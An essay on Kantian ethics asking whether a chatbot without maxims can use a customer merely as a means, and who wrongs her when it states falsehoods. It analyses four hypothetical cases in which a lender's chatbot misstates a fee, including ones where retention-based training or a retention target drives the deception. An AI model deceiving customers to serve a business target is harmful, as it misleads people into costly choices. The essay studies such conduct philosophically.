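# Whether an AI system without maxims can use a person, and who does the wrong when it states falsehoods

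## The question and the ideas from Kant behind it

Kantian ethics is moral theory based on the work of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). One of its best-known claims is that it is wrong to use another person merely as a means, that is, to make them serve your purpose as if they were a tool. Kant's standard example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't.

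Banks, airlines and shops now use chatbots (programs that answer questions in ordinary language) to serve customers, and some of the answers are false. A customer who loses money by acting on a false answer may well feel used, as the cheated lender in the example does. But the man who cheated the lender knew his promise was empty and made it to get the money. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot has purposes, knows anything, or does things for reasons. If it does not, there may be no one who used the customer.

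*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a robot "cannot (at present) mean what it says" and that deception is a problem throughout human-robot interaction. The second claim rests on the first, since a machine deceives people by seeming to care when it does not. According to an argument in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026), designers can make a system seem trustworthy or emotionally responsive while concealing aims such as data collection or commercial gain. On that view, the company, rather than the chatbot, is using people.

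### The Formula of Humanity and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that each agent must use humanity, in their own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Philosophers call this the Formula of Humanity. It is one of several wordings Kant gives of the categorical imperative, the command that binds people whatever they want. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set purposes and act on reasons, not membership of the species.

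His argument for it is roughly this. The things people want have worth only because somebody wants them. If all worth were conditional in that way, no command could bind everyone. So a command can bind everyone only if something has worth in itself, and Kant finds this worth in rational nature. Each rational being regards its own existence as an end in itself, for a reason that holds for every other rational being too. Kant calls this last step a postulate and leaves its defence to the end of the book. Beings without reason are "things", which have worth only as means. Rational beings are "persons", and their standing limits what anyone may do with them.

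Kant returns to the false promise several times in the book. At 4:422 in the standard numbering, he asks whether the borrower's principle could be a law for everyone. If everyone in distress promised whatever occurred to him, with no intention of keeping it, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower, whose plan depends on being believed, could not get his money by making one.

At 4:429–430, Kant applies the Formula of Humanity to the same case and considers the lender. The borrower, he writes, "wills to make use of another human being merely as means". The lender cannot possibly be in harmony with this way of behaving towards him, and so cannot "contain in himself the end of this action". Translators differ over the wording: where one has "be in harmony with", Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), has "consent to". She explains that a lender who agrees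 to an ordinary loan takes on the borrower's purpose of having the money for a while. A borrower who promises falsely means to keep it for good. The lender does not know this, so he has not agreed to what is happening to him. Philosophers dispute whether the wrong lies in the missing consent, in the impossibility of consent, or in the borrower's readiness to go ahead without it.

Kant allows no exceptions to the rule against using people merely as means. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains, a surgeon who takes an unwilling patient's organs to save five others does wrong even if five lives outweigh one. Much other writing on deceptive machines departs from this position. On the view in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, a system that pretends to care would be excusable if it increased utility enough.

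### Maxims, ends, use and imputation

A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a kind of act, C a kind of circumstance and E an end. The borrower's maxim is that when he believes he is short of money (C), he will borrow on a promise he knows he will not keep (A), in order to get out of trouble (E). Two people can do outwardly the same thing on different maxims, as when one grocer gives the right change out of honesty and another out of fear of bad reviews. Kant's tests apply first to the maxim and second to the visible conduct. A machine without a maxim would therefore be awkward for anyone who wanted to bring a Kantian charge against it, because there would be nothing to test.

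An end is a purpose that an agent adopts and takes means to achieve. A woman who saves every month for a house has the house as her end, while a man who would like a house but saves nothing only wishes for one. Kant adds in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797) that an agent must set its ends itself. Other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, but they cannot force me to have an end, because "I can only make something an end to myself". A conscript who digs a trench at gunpoint serves the general's end without sharing it. This condition bears on whether a machine can have an end when an engineer set its target.

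To use a person as a means is to make that person serve one's own end, and this is usually harmless. In an example of Kant's that Kleingeld cites, a householder uses a mason to get a house built, and the mason uses the householder to get money. Passengers use bus drivers, and students use professors. Benefiting from somebody does not by itself count as using them. A runner who enjoys the singing of a stranger she happens to pass has not used him, since she has done nothing to make his singing serve her plans.

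Kant forbids using a person merely as a means, and his model case is the false promise. The exact conditions for such use are disputed, but two points are fairly secure, and both matter for chatbots. The first is that using a person merely as a means requires using that person, which Kleingeld calls trivial but sometimes overlooked. She also points out that Kant's own verb in the formula is "use" (*gebrauchen*), and that influential English translations blurred this by writing "treat", a much broader word. Someone who ignores a drowning stranger's cries does something terrible, but he does not use the stranger. The second point, which this example also shows, is that a person can act wrongly without using anyone merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who shows contempt for another without using him for anything.

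Imputation is the judgement that someone is the author of a deed and answerable for it. If a neighbour saws through a branch and it falls on a parked car, people impute the damage to the neighbour, but nobody imputes it to the tree if a storm brings the branch down. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant defines a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and a thing as whatever cannot be the subject of imputation. An unintentional breach of duty, such as a bookkeeper carelessly overcharging a client, can still be imputed, and Kant calls it a fault (*culpa*). If the bookkeeper overcharges the client intentionally, aware that this breaches a duty, Kant calls it a crime (*dolus*). He also distinguishes the judgement that someone did a deed from the judgement that also fixes its legal consequences, which is for a court to make.

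### How a chatbot comes to output a sentence

A chatbot involves a developer, the organisation that trains the model; a deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or service; and a user, who types the question. One company can be both developer and deployer. The developer starts with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large store of text. A training program runs through the text and adjusts the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to whichever word, or fragment of a word, comes next. After enough rounds the network can continue almost any text fluently. People or other models then score its replies, and the program adjusts the numbers to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The deployer adds instructions, which the user usually cannot see, about what the chatbot is for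 and how it should answer, and often attaches documents such as a price list. When a question arrives, the model takes the instructions, documents and question as one long text, computes probabilities for the next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. No person writes the reply, and nothing in this procedure checks it against the facts unless the developer or deployer builds in such a check.

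Most English verbs for describing a chatbot's output come from human conversation. Here, saying that a chatbot "states" something means only that the words appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone asserted them.

### The four loan cases

Maya has a personal loan and expects a bad month. She is thinking of moving the loan to a competitor with easier terms, but first she asks her own lender's chatbot what it would cost to pause her payments. The reply falsely states that pausing is free, when the lender charges a fee for every paused month. Maya stays with the lender, pauses her payments and later finds the fee on her statement.

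The story has four versions. The sentence on the screen and Maya's loss are the same in each, but the sentence comes about in a different way.

1. The error case. Nobody wanted the falsehood. The lender's staff forgot to attach the fee schedule, and the model produced a plausible continuation, perhaps because many of the loan pages in its training text describe free payment pauses.

2. The instruction case. The lender's hidden instructions tell the chatbot to answer questions about pausing by stating that it is free. A manager who knew about the fee wrote that line, and the model's reply follows it.

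3. The training case. Nobody wrote any such line. During the further training, the developer rewarded conversations after which the customer stayed with the company. Reassuring replies tended to keep customers, some of the reassuring replies were false, and the training made the false ones more probable along with the true ones. The chatbot now produces comforting falsehoods about fees, deadlines and credit scores alike. No one chose this habit.

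4. The target case. The chatbot's instructions contain the true fee schedule and a target, which is to keep as many customers as possible. Nothing in them tells it to misstate the fee, and the reply misstates the fee anyway. Engineers later rerun the conversation. When they delete the target, the reply gives the correct fee. When they replace it with a target of reducing the number of paused loans, the reply exaggerates the fee. The schedule stays the same throughout, and the falsehood follows the target.

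The lender keeps a customer in all four versions, so we cannot tell them apart by what it gains, just as the runner's enjoyment does not show that she used the singer. We cannot tell them apart by Maya's experience either, because the four conversations are identical to her. If she complains that the chatbot used her, the complaint feels equally apt in each version, though it can hardly be equally true in all of them.

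The cases separate two questions that Maya's complaint combines. One is whether the system used her. This question is most pressing in the target case, where the false statement changes with the target much as a human liar's story changes with what he wants. Whether that resemblance is enough to count as using her depends on what using a person requires and on whether a target in a set of instructions can be an end in Kant's sense.

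The other question is whether anyone used Maya if the system did not. In the instruction case, a manager knew the truth and wanted her to believe something else. In the training case, the developer wanted customers to stay but never asked for a falsehood. In the error case, it is hard to name anyone who wanted anything from her mistake. So in at least some of the cases, it may be that nobody used her, though that alone would not show that nobody wronged her.

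## Whether using a person requires acting on a maxim

Suppose that the lender's chatbot has no maxim. Whether that is so is a separate dispute, but supposing it lets us compare philosophers' accounts of using a person merely as a means by asking whether, on each account, the chatbot could still use Maya. The target case is the best test, because there the false statement follows the target. If the chatbot doesn't use her in that case, it is unlikely to use her in the others.

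Philosophers also test their accounts against a few stock examples, and an account that seems right about chatbots may fail on these. A bystander who ignores a drowning stranger doesn't seem to use him, while a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for organs that will save five others does seem to use that patient merely as a means. In Kleingeld's example, a genocidal dictator subjects people from the group she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One of them believes that the results will help so many people that his own agony is worth it, and he genuinely consents, though the dictator would have gone ahead anyway. Kleingeld thinks it would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means.

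### Kleingeld's definition

Kleingeld defines using someone merely as a means in three clauses:

1. The agent uses another person as a means to her own ends.
2. She does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use depend on the other person's consent.
3. "Consent" here means that the person actually and genuinely agrees to serve that end in that particular way.

The first clause keeps Kant's verb "use" instead of the translators' "treat", which affects when consent is required. A passer-by who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger acts without her consent, and some critics concluded that any rule requiring actual consent would forbid it. On Kleingeld's reading, the passer-by's end is to save the jogger's life and his means is the CPR. He doesn't use her as a means, so the consent requirement doesn't apply.

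On Kleingeld's account, an agent uses another person if and only if, in the practical reasoning behind her action, that person serves to realise or promote her ends. Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and maxims are its general premises. Benefiting from someone is not enough, as with the runner and the singer, and neither is it enough that an onlooker would describe the scene as use. Kleingeld imagines a woman at a music festival after dark who wants to rest without sitting in the mud. She sits down on what she takes for a large bag, but it is a man who has drunk himself into a coma. An onlooker might say that she is using the man as a seat. In her own reasoning she is using a bag, and Kleingeld holds that her description is the one that counts. Kant's formula addresses the agent, and when he applies it to his examples he refers to what the agent "wills" and "has in mind".

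The second clause rests on Kant's restatement of the formula a few pages later, where he writes that a rational being must serve "in every maxim as the limiting condition" of the ends that people merely happen to choose (4:436). Kleingeld reads this as a general condition on the agent's reasoning. Individual maxims need not mention consent, since the good maxims in Kant's own examples don't. The dictator's reasoning has no such condition, so she uses the willing victim merely as a means, along with the rest. She would still do so if she picked only volunteers because that amused her.

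For the third clause, Kleingeld draws on Kant's remarks on servants and contracts. In a lecture transcript from the period of the *Groundwork*, Kant says of a servant under contract that "He must also will it". A job applicant may wholeheartedly endorse an employer's maxim of offering fair terms and still turn the job down, so the employer needs the applicant's consent to being used, and approval of her maxim can't replace it. Deceit, misinformation or misunderstanding can make consent spurious. By that standard, Maya doesn't genuinely consent to paying for the paused months in any of the four versions.

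If the chatbot has no maxims, it still satisfies the second clause, because something without moral principles never makes anything conditional on consent as a matter of moral principle. But Maya's complaint fails on the first clause. Without maxims, the chatbot does no practical reasoning of the kind Kleingeld has in mind, and so no reasoning in which Maya serves an end.

The festival example does not show by itself that using a person requires acting on a maxim. The woman has an end and a plan, and she fails to use the man only because she is mistaken about what she is sitting on. Someone could accept that verdict and still think that the chatbot in the target case uses Maya, on the ground that its instructions and the conversation mark her as a customer to keep. The argument that the chatbot does not use her rests on Kant's wording, which shows that he is assessing the principles of agents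 who reason about what to do. That is good evidence of what Kant meant by using a person merely as a means, which is all that Kleingeld sets out to determine. It is weaker evidence that nothing else counts as using a person.

### Consent to the maxim

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill defines using another as a mere means, in the version Kleingeld quotes, as acting on a maxim that the other cannot also adopt. The cheated lender can't agree to a maxim of cheating him. O'Neill adds that people can consent to something only if refusing would stop or change it. Deception and coercion make such refusal impossible. Because a chatbot without maxims has none for Maya to agree or disagree with, it cannot use her on this account.

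The drowning stranger is a problem for the account. Suppose the bystander acts on a maxim of never helping anyone. The stranger wants help and cannot agree to that maxim, so the account implies that the bystander uses him merely as a means by walking past. Kant denies this of the egoist who refuses to help. Arrests are also a problem. Fahmy (2022) points out in *Never Merely as a Means* that a suspect can't avert an arrest by withholding his consent, yet Kant thinks the state may sometimes use force.

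The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that leaves out the maxim and asks only whether the person used is able to consent to that use. If he isn't, the agent uses him merely as a means. Its *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* explain that the maxim is left out because it is notoriously difficult to say precisely what Kant means by one. The shorter version keeps most of O'Neill's point about deceit. A customer whom a repairman tricks into an expensive repair has no real chance to refuse, because he doesn't know what the repairman is doing, and Maya is in much the same position. But this version still speaks of an agent's "use" of a person, so it leaves open whether the chatbot uses anyone.

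### Objections to Kleingeld since 2020

Several philosophers have criticized the 2020 definition, and *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024) replies to most of them. Oliver Sensen's objection would help Maya most. He holds that the Formula of Humanity concerns observable conduct, and that maxims matter, if at all, only among friends, family and close associates. If he is right, the chatbot's lack of a maxim is no defence. Kleingeld answers with Kant's restatement of the formula, for which she now prefers the translation "for every maxim". She also cites Kant's example of the man who never helps people in need, whose maxim concerns strangers. On this point, Kant's text supports Kleingeld more than Sensen.

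Claudia Blöser objects that people can consent to being used merely as means, so their consent can't be enough to make the use permissible. She imagines a dictator who is confident of finding enough volunteers and so experiments only on them. Kleingeld replies that Blöser has left out the words "as a matter of moral principle". This dictator limits herself to volunteers for convenience, and would still be using them merely as means.

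A thief is a harder case for the first clause. Fahmy describes one who opens an unlocked car and takes a shopping bag from the seat. He need not think about the owner at all, in which case she has no place in his practical reasoning. Yet Kant lists attacks on other people's property among his examples of using them merely as means. Kleingeld replies that people's property is so closely related to them that whoever takes it for his own purposes uses them, just as he would if he took a kidney. This preserves the verdict that the thief uses the owner, but it weakens the clause, since she now counts as used although she enters his reasoning only through her bag. Even the weaker clause excludes a system with no practical reasoning, because the thief still has an end and takes the bag as a means to it.

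*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* challenges the idea of consent itself. Kant's remark about the lender uses the verb *einstimmen*, which translators render as "agree" or "consent". The paper lists twenty other passages where Kant uses the verb or related words, and in most of them "consent" would be strained or make no sense, as when he writes of bringing nature into *Einstimmung* with freedom. "Align" would be closer. The paper also argues that Kant thought people could consent to being used merely as means. He believed that unmarried couples who sleep together use each other merely as means, even if both are willing.

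This is strong evidence against basing an account on one word in the passage about the lender. It weakens Kleingeld's case less than it weakens some others, because her argument for actual consent also rests on the remarks about servants and contracts, where Kant uses other words. The paper finds no duty in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* that Kant derives from a consent condition, while Kleingeld reads its passages on contracts as applying one.

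*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* proposes giving up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for using someone merely as a means. On this view, whether an action does so depends on what the action means, and judging that requires understanding the agent's culture, background beliefs, character, circumstances and intentions. Consent can help explain a verdict but is not a test for it. A system without beliefs, character or intentions has little on this list except circumstances, so the approach is harder to apply to machines than it may seem. One could interpret the reply about the fee by looking at the culture and intentions of the people who built the system, but that would be interpreting something those people did.

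### Accounts that start from the action or the intention

Christine Korsgaard's test is whether the other person could assent to your way of acting. As Kleingeld reports it, you fail the test if something makes assent impossible, whether or not the other person would in fact refuse. A lender who believes a false promise can't assent to what the borrower is really doing, and a lender who sees through it can no longer accept it as a promise. Samuel Kahn illustrates this with a lying promise made to get twenty dollars from someone who knows it is a lie. The intended victim may decide to hand over the money, but he cannot consent to the deceit, because it would not be deceit if the two of them arranged it together.

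The test doesn't mention maxims, and Maya can't assent to being deceived about the fee. But she could assent to a chatbot's displaying a false sentence about the fee, for instance if she were helping to check it for errors. So the outcome depends on how we describe what the chatbot did. It fails the test if we describe it as deceiving her, but we can't justify that description until we know what in the system amounts to deceit. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* in fact groups Korsgaard with O'Neill, as philosophers who look to the agent's maxim.

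The organ case raises the same problem. According to Kleingeld, nothing about using a man's organs to save five people prevents him from agreeing to it, since a radical altruist might. By Korsgaard's test, then, a surgeon who never asks would not be using him merely as a means. Korsgaard could reply that forceful actions, like deceptive ones, leave the victim no opportunity to consent. If we describe the surgeon as taking the organs by force, the test gives the right result, but that result depends heavily on how we describe the act.

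Another formulation of Korsgaard's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits the target case better. It holds that the other person cannot share your end if the way you act prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. The false fee plainly matters here, since it keeps Maya from choosing whether to be one of the customers whom the lender retains. The formulation requires an end but no general principle. But if young hikers get lost on a mountain and, out of embarrassment, secretly follow an experienced stranger down, they prevent him from choosing whether to guide them. The formulation then implies that they use him merely as a means, which seems harsh. Lina Papadaki has suggested adding that the person must have a right to make the choice, which helps with the hikers but makes the account depend on a prior theory of rights.

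Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes whether an agent uses someone from what makes doing so wrong. He first proposed that an agent uses another if she intentionally does something to him in order to achieve an end. But by that definition, a concert usher uses a spectator when she pushes him aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony, even though he is only in her way. So Kerstein added that the agent must also intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to the end. The usher doesn't intend this, so she doesn't use the spectator. Nor does the bystander use the drowning stranger, but the surgeon does use the healthy patient, because the surgeon's end requires the patient's presence.

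The target in the fourth case is to keep a customer, which requires Maya's participation. On Kerstein's account, the chatbot therefore uses her if it can intend things and have ends, whether or not it also has maxims. This difference from Kleingeld's account matters if a system could have a goal and select outputs to reach it without holding any general principle of action. Kerstein's account still requires intentions, so a thing without them doesn't use anyone. Some find the account implausibly broad because it counts a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life as using him.

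Using someone merely as a means requires a further condition beyond using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one based on practical irrationality, or pursuing ends that defeat one another. An agent uses someone merely as a means if that person couldn't rationally pursue the agent's immediate end alongside some end of his own, and wouldn't give up his own end even if he knew what would follow. If the competitor's terms really are easier for Maya, she can't rationally pursue both her end of getting through a bad month as cheaply as she can and the target of keeping her where she is. She wouldn't sacrifice her end for the lender's retention figures, so she can't share the end that the false reply served. The condition also fits the surgeon and his patient, but it doesn't cover the dictator's volunteer, who may share the dictator's immediate end of getting the results. It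 also has an awkward implication for sport. Two players who each want to be the sole champion can't share each other's end, so each would be using the other merely as a means even in a fair match.

### Accounts that start from duties, rights or attitudes

Fahmy thinks the example of the false promise has misled people, because it involves a kind of duty from which the other person can release you. For example, you may take my money only if I agree. She calls such duties consent-sensitive. Others are consent-insensitive, and her main example is the duty not to kill someone as a means to your own ends, which binds you even if that person gives you permission. On her account, you use another person merely as a means if and only if you use them as a means and doing so violates a duty of either kind that you owe them.

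This account works well on the stock examples. The bystander doesn't use the stranger, the surgeon violates a duty to his patient, and the volunteer can't release the dictator from her duty not to do lethal harm. But it requires us to know what we owe people before we can say whether we are using them merely as means. Fahmy accepts this, and derives the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end. The account doesn't mention maxims, but it covers the chatbot only if the chatbot owes Maya a duty. The lender's employees may well owe her one. If we say that the chatbot does, we are already counting it among the beings to whom we impute deeds.

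Japa Pallikkathayil goes further and drops the requirement of use. On this account, a person treats another merely as a means if and only if he violates her rights or "expresses the denial" of her claim to equal practical standing (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A robber who shoves a pedestrian aside as he flees treats her merely as a means, and so does someone who ridicules her. In the organ case, the surgeon violates the patient's rights. The dictator's contempt for her volunteer expresses a denial of his standing, whatever he agreed to. Walking past the drowning stranger may well count too, if it expresses the view that his life doesn't matter, and that would conflict with Kant's treatment of the egoist. The account differs greatly from the ordinary idea of using somebody, as Pallikkathayil seems to acknowledge.

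A chatbot's reply might express a denial of someone's equal standing without any maxim behind it, as can a shop sign that turns away members of a minority. But we take the sign's denial to be the shopkeeper's, which suggests looking for the person whose denial the chatbot's reply expresses. Maya's false fee is a poor example of such expression anyway, because it is a polite sentence about money, and whatever wrong it does her depends on its being false.

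Derek Parfit offers what he calls a rough definition, based on attitudes. We use someone merely as a means if we use him and also regard him as a mere tool, whose well-being and moral claims we ignore and whom we would treat in whatever way best served our aims. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a gangster who regards a barista in this way but pays for his coffee and harms nobody. Parfit concludes that the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong, which Kant could not accept. The definition also excludes Kant's model case, a man who makes a false promise, if the man would stop short of bankrupting his victim, because he then doesn't regard her as a mere tool.

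Robert Audi's related definition refers to a purely instrumental motivation, with no concern for the other aspects of what one is doing and a disposition not to acquire any. Parfit and Audi both describe a way of regarding or being motivated towards a person, which takes more than a lack of concern. A vending machine lacks concern for its customers, but it has no such attitude towards them. A system with no attitudes therefore meets neither definition, even if its output, like that of the chatbot in the target case, never varies with Maya's good for its own sake.

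T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), makes the gangster case less puzzling by distinguishing whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which is what the agent's reasons show about his relations with other people. On this view, the gangster's purchase is permissible, though its meaning is ugly. The encyclopedia describes an office salesman who threatens to reveal a colleague's homosexuality unless she gives him a list of sales leads. Everybody knows she is gay, company policy entitles him to the list anyway, and she takes the threat for a bad joke and gives him the list. Some hold that he treats her merely as a means and acts wrongly. A philosopher who follows Scanlon can say that he reveals a faulty attitude but does nothing impermissible.

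If the chatbot has no reasons of its own, its reply has no meaning of this kind. We can still ask whether it is permissible for people to let a system give such replies to borrowers. Given Scanlon's separation of meaning from permissibility, Maya can therefore object to what happened without proving that anything regarded her as a tool. But the separation doesn't support her specific complaint that the chatbot used her.

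### A formal version with goals in place of maxims

Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned the Formula of Humanity into definitions that a computer can apply, so that robots and software could check whether an action is permissible. They say they aren't trying to find the correct interpretation of Kant.

A model in their system lists the possible actions, the background conditions, the consequences and the persons whose interests count. Equations state which events bring about which others. A table records whom each action or consequence affects, for good or ill, and a further list gives the goals of each action. One event is a cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. The main definitions then run as follows:

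- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively.
- On Reading 1, an action treats a person *as a means* if it causes something that affects her, and that thing in turn causes one of the goals. The action itself can also be the thing that affects her.
- On Reading 2, an action treats a person *as a means* if it has any direct consequence that affects her, whether or not this helps to bring about a goal.
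- An action is *permissible* if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

Bentzen and Lindner apply these definitions to a false promise. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money forever. Borrowing affects Alice negatively and brings about the goal, so Bob treats her as a means on both readings. The goal also affects her negatively, so he does not treat her as an end, and the action is impermissible.

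The target case has the same structure. The action is to misstate the fee. It causes Maya to believe that pausing is free, and this belief causes two things, that she stays and that she later pays the fee. We can write the equations like this, where ":=" means "is true exactly when":

- *believes := misstate*
- *stays := believes*
- *charged := believes*

The only goal is *stays*. The false belief and the charge affect Maya negatively, and so does staying if the competitor's terms are easier. Staying affects the lender positively. On Reading 1, Maya is a means because the misstatement causes the belief, the belief affects her, and she would not have stayed without it. On Reading 2, she is a means because the belief is a direct consequence that affects her. She is not an end, since the goal doesn't benefit her. The chatbot's action is therefore impermissible on both readings, and the calculation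 doesn't use a maxim.

The result depends heavily on the list of goals, which the modeler writes. In the target case she would have some reason to list *stays*, because the false statement changed when the engineers changed the target. In the error case she might instead list answering the question as the goal, and record no effect of that goal on Maya. Maya is then no longer a means on Reading 1, because her false belief doesn't help to bring about an answer. On Reading 2 Maya is still a means, and since the goal doesn't benefit her, a plain mistake counts as a violation of the Formula of Humanity. The definitions don't establish in either case that the chatbot has the goal. They also require the agent to be on the list of persons whose interests count, so anyone who models the chatbot as the agent has to include it there, along with Maya and the lender.

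The definitions do fairly well on the standard examples. Neither rescuing nor ignoring the drowning stranger uses him in a forbidden way, and Bentzen and Lindner add a separate principle that one should choose the permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. Under the definitions, the surgeon's patient is a means and not an end, and so is the dictator's volunteer, as long as the list of goals contains nothing that benefits the volunteer. The models don't include consent.

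That omission makes the definitions too strict in some cases. Under them, Bob acts impermissibly if he gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, since Alice's happiness is not among his goals. A passenger may take a taxi only if the driver's earnings are among her goals. In other cases the definitions are too lenient. Suppose that, unknown to Maya, the competitor's loan has a ruinous clause, so staying is better for her. The goal now benefits her, so the same false statement becomes permissible on both readings, although she still pays a fee that the reply denied. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's formula forbids even tricking an egoist into supporting a good cause.

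### Whether Maya's complaint settles the matter

Maya may reasonably be impatient with all this. She complains that a falsehood steered her into serving a purpose she hadn't agreed to serve, and her complaint would be the same whatever produced the falsehood. Why should it matter to her what went on inside the speaker?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that focus on the agent from accounts that focus on the patient, the person whom the agent uses. Patient-focused accounts apply only once someone has used Maya, though they seem to suit her case because they make whether she was *merely* a means depend on her consent or her ends. A hailstorm that ruins her roof doesn't use her, even though she can't consent to it.

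Two examples in Kleingeld's reply to Irina Schumski test the objection more directly. Schumski had asked whether it is enough that the agent believes she has the other's consent. Immanuela, a conscientious medical researcher, takes every care to obtain informed consent, but one subject's identical twin tricks her by giving it in the subject's place. Maleficent, another researcher, experiments on people who she believes have not consented. Immanuela's subject never consented either, and could make the same complaint as Maleficent's subjects. Kleingeld holds that only Maleficent uses people merely as means. Immanuela's subject has been wronged, but by her sister. The answer would change if Immanuela were to blame for her false belief, like a man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort and tells himself that she consents.

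A person can also be used and have no complaint. The dictator's volunteer doesn't object, and the salesman's colleague noticed nothing worse than a bad joke. So even if Maya would have the same complaint in all four versions, that is weak evidence that the same thing happened to her in each.

Kleingeld can still accept part of the objection. She separates the outward action from the reasoning behind it. Her example in the 2020 paper is a would-be hero who roams the parks looking for collapsed joggers to resuscitate so that he can become famous, and who would leave them by the side of the road if they were no use to him. He wrongly uses the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, but duty requires resuscitating her and it would be absurd to forbid it, so Kleingeld judges his action differently from his maxim.

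In 2024 Kleingeld added a rule that works in the other direction. Under this rule, an outward action is contrary to duty if nobody could perform it without using others merely as means. She calls her argument for the rule somewhat tentative. One surgeon might take an unsuspecting patient's organs on a utilitarian principle and another for money, and we can condemn either operation without knowing the surgeon's motive. She puts deceiving and stealing in the same class. So a victim can identify some wrongs without investigating anyone's motives, which looks like what Maya wants.

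To apply the rule, we have to say what the outward action was. If it was giving a borrower false information about a fee, people can do this by honest mistake, without using anyone. If it was deceiving a borrower about a fee, the rule condemns it, but "deceiving" already implies something about the speaker. The four replies are identical on the screen, but that doesn't make them the same outward action. The rule doesn't dispense with maxims either. In a footnote, Kleingeld explains that people do perform outward actions on maxims, and that we can sometimes judge the action without knowing the details of the maxim. So if a clerk knowingly misled Maya, she wouldn't have to prove whether he did it for a bonus or out of spite. This doesn't help her against a chatbot that, by supposition, has no maxim whose details we could leave aside.

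An example that Sensen raised against Kleingeld is closer to Maya's position. Chemical runoff from a mine poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld replies that we can't judge the mine owner from the harm alone. If he deliberately treated the neighbour's land as a convenient dump, without asking her, he used her merely as a means. If he was negligent, he didn't use her at all, though he still violated the Formula of Humanity by failing to treat her as an end. If it was an accident, he may have done her no wrong. The neighbour's water is equally bad in each case, and she has to find out what the owner knew and intended before she can say that he used her.

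## Whether an AI system can have maxims or ends

The chatbot's lack of a maxim has so far been an assumption. Most Kantians who write about machines would accept it, but for different reasons, several of which concern whether a machine could be moral. Showing that a machine can't be moral doesn't answer Maya's complaint, because someone can have a maxim without acting morally. The man who borrows on a false promise, for example, has the maxim that Kant condemns. Clearing the chatbot of using her requires showing that it can't have even a bad maxim.

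### What having a maxim takes

In the *Groundwork* (4:412), Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. He calls this capacity a will. A falling stone follows the law of gravity without any idea of it, whereas the borrower is guided by his idea of what he is doing and why. In a footnote at 4:421, Kant adds that a maxim may reflect a person's ignorance or inclinations (roughly, habitual desires), while the law is the principle on which he ought to act. So having a maxim doesn't require wisdom or goodness.

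Mandle (2023) argues in *Maxims* that a maxim must include both the agent's end and his incentive, which is whatever he takes to be good about the act or the end. Kant's shopkeeper might charge a child the fair price out of honesty or for the sake of his reputation, and his maxim has to include his end to distinguish the two. Kant adds in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that an incentive can move a free being only if he has "incorporated it into his maxim". On this view, hunger can lead a man to steal bread only if he counts his hunger as a reason to steal it.

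We impute a deed to someone because he adopted the maxim behind it and could have adopted another. According to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:223), a person is subject only to laws that he gives himself. Kumar, in *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*, applies this to machines and argues that an AI system remains a thing unless it can give itself laws and act on them.

Mandle's reading is less demanding in one respect. The agent needn't have had the maxim in mind, and attributing one to her implies nothing about how she deliberated. Someone who hands back extra change without thinking still acts on a maxim. So the fact that nothing in a chatbot resembles a person deliberating before she speaks doesn't show that it lacks maxims. But the agent must be capable of reflecting on her actions and determining her maxims by reasoning. Mandle also thinks that for Kant every action has a maxim, which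 other scholars dispute. If Mandle is right, a system without maxims doesn't act at all in Kant's sense, and "the chatbot misled Maya" describes an event, like "the ice brought down the power line".

Nobody can observe a maxim directly, but maxims support predictions about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Mandle's shopkeeper would have charged the same price if the child had been taller or had arrived five minutes later. If he would have overcharged her when he was sure that nobody would find out, he was concerned about his reputation. The engineers who rerun Maya's conversation are testing the chatbot in a similar way. In the target case, its replies vary just as they would if it had the maxim of misstating fees to keep customers.

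But laws of nature also support such predictions. In one of Kant's examples a ship drifts downstream, and Mandle points out that it would have done so even with an extra crew member or a coat of red paint. He takes a maxim to be a causal law that covers only one agent, who gives it to herself. The reruns show that the target governs the reply, but they can't show that the chatbot gave itself the target.

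### Freedom, inclination and judgement

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue against Kantian machines on the basis of duty, the categorical imperative and freedom. In the argument from duty, they compare AI systems with Kant's prudent merchant, whose fair prices conform to duty although he doesn't charge them out of duty. This comparison does little to show that machines lack maxims, since the merchant has one.

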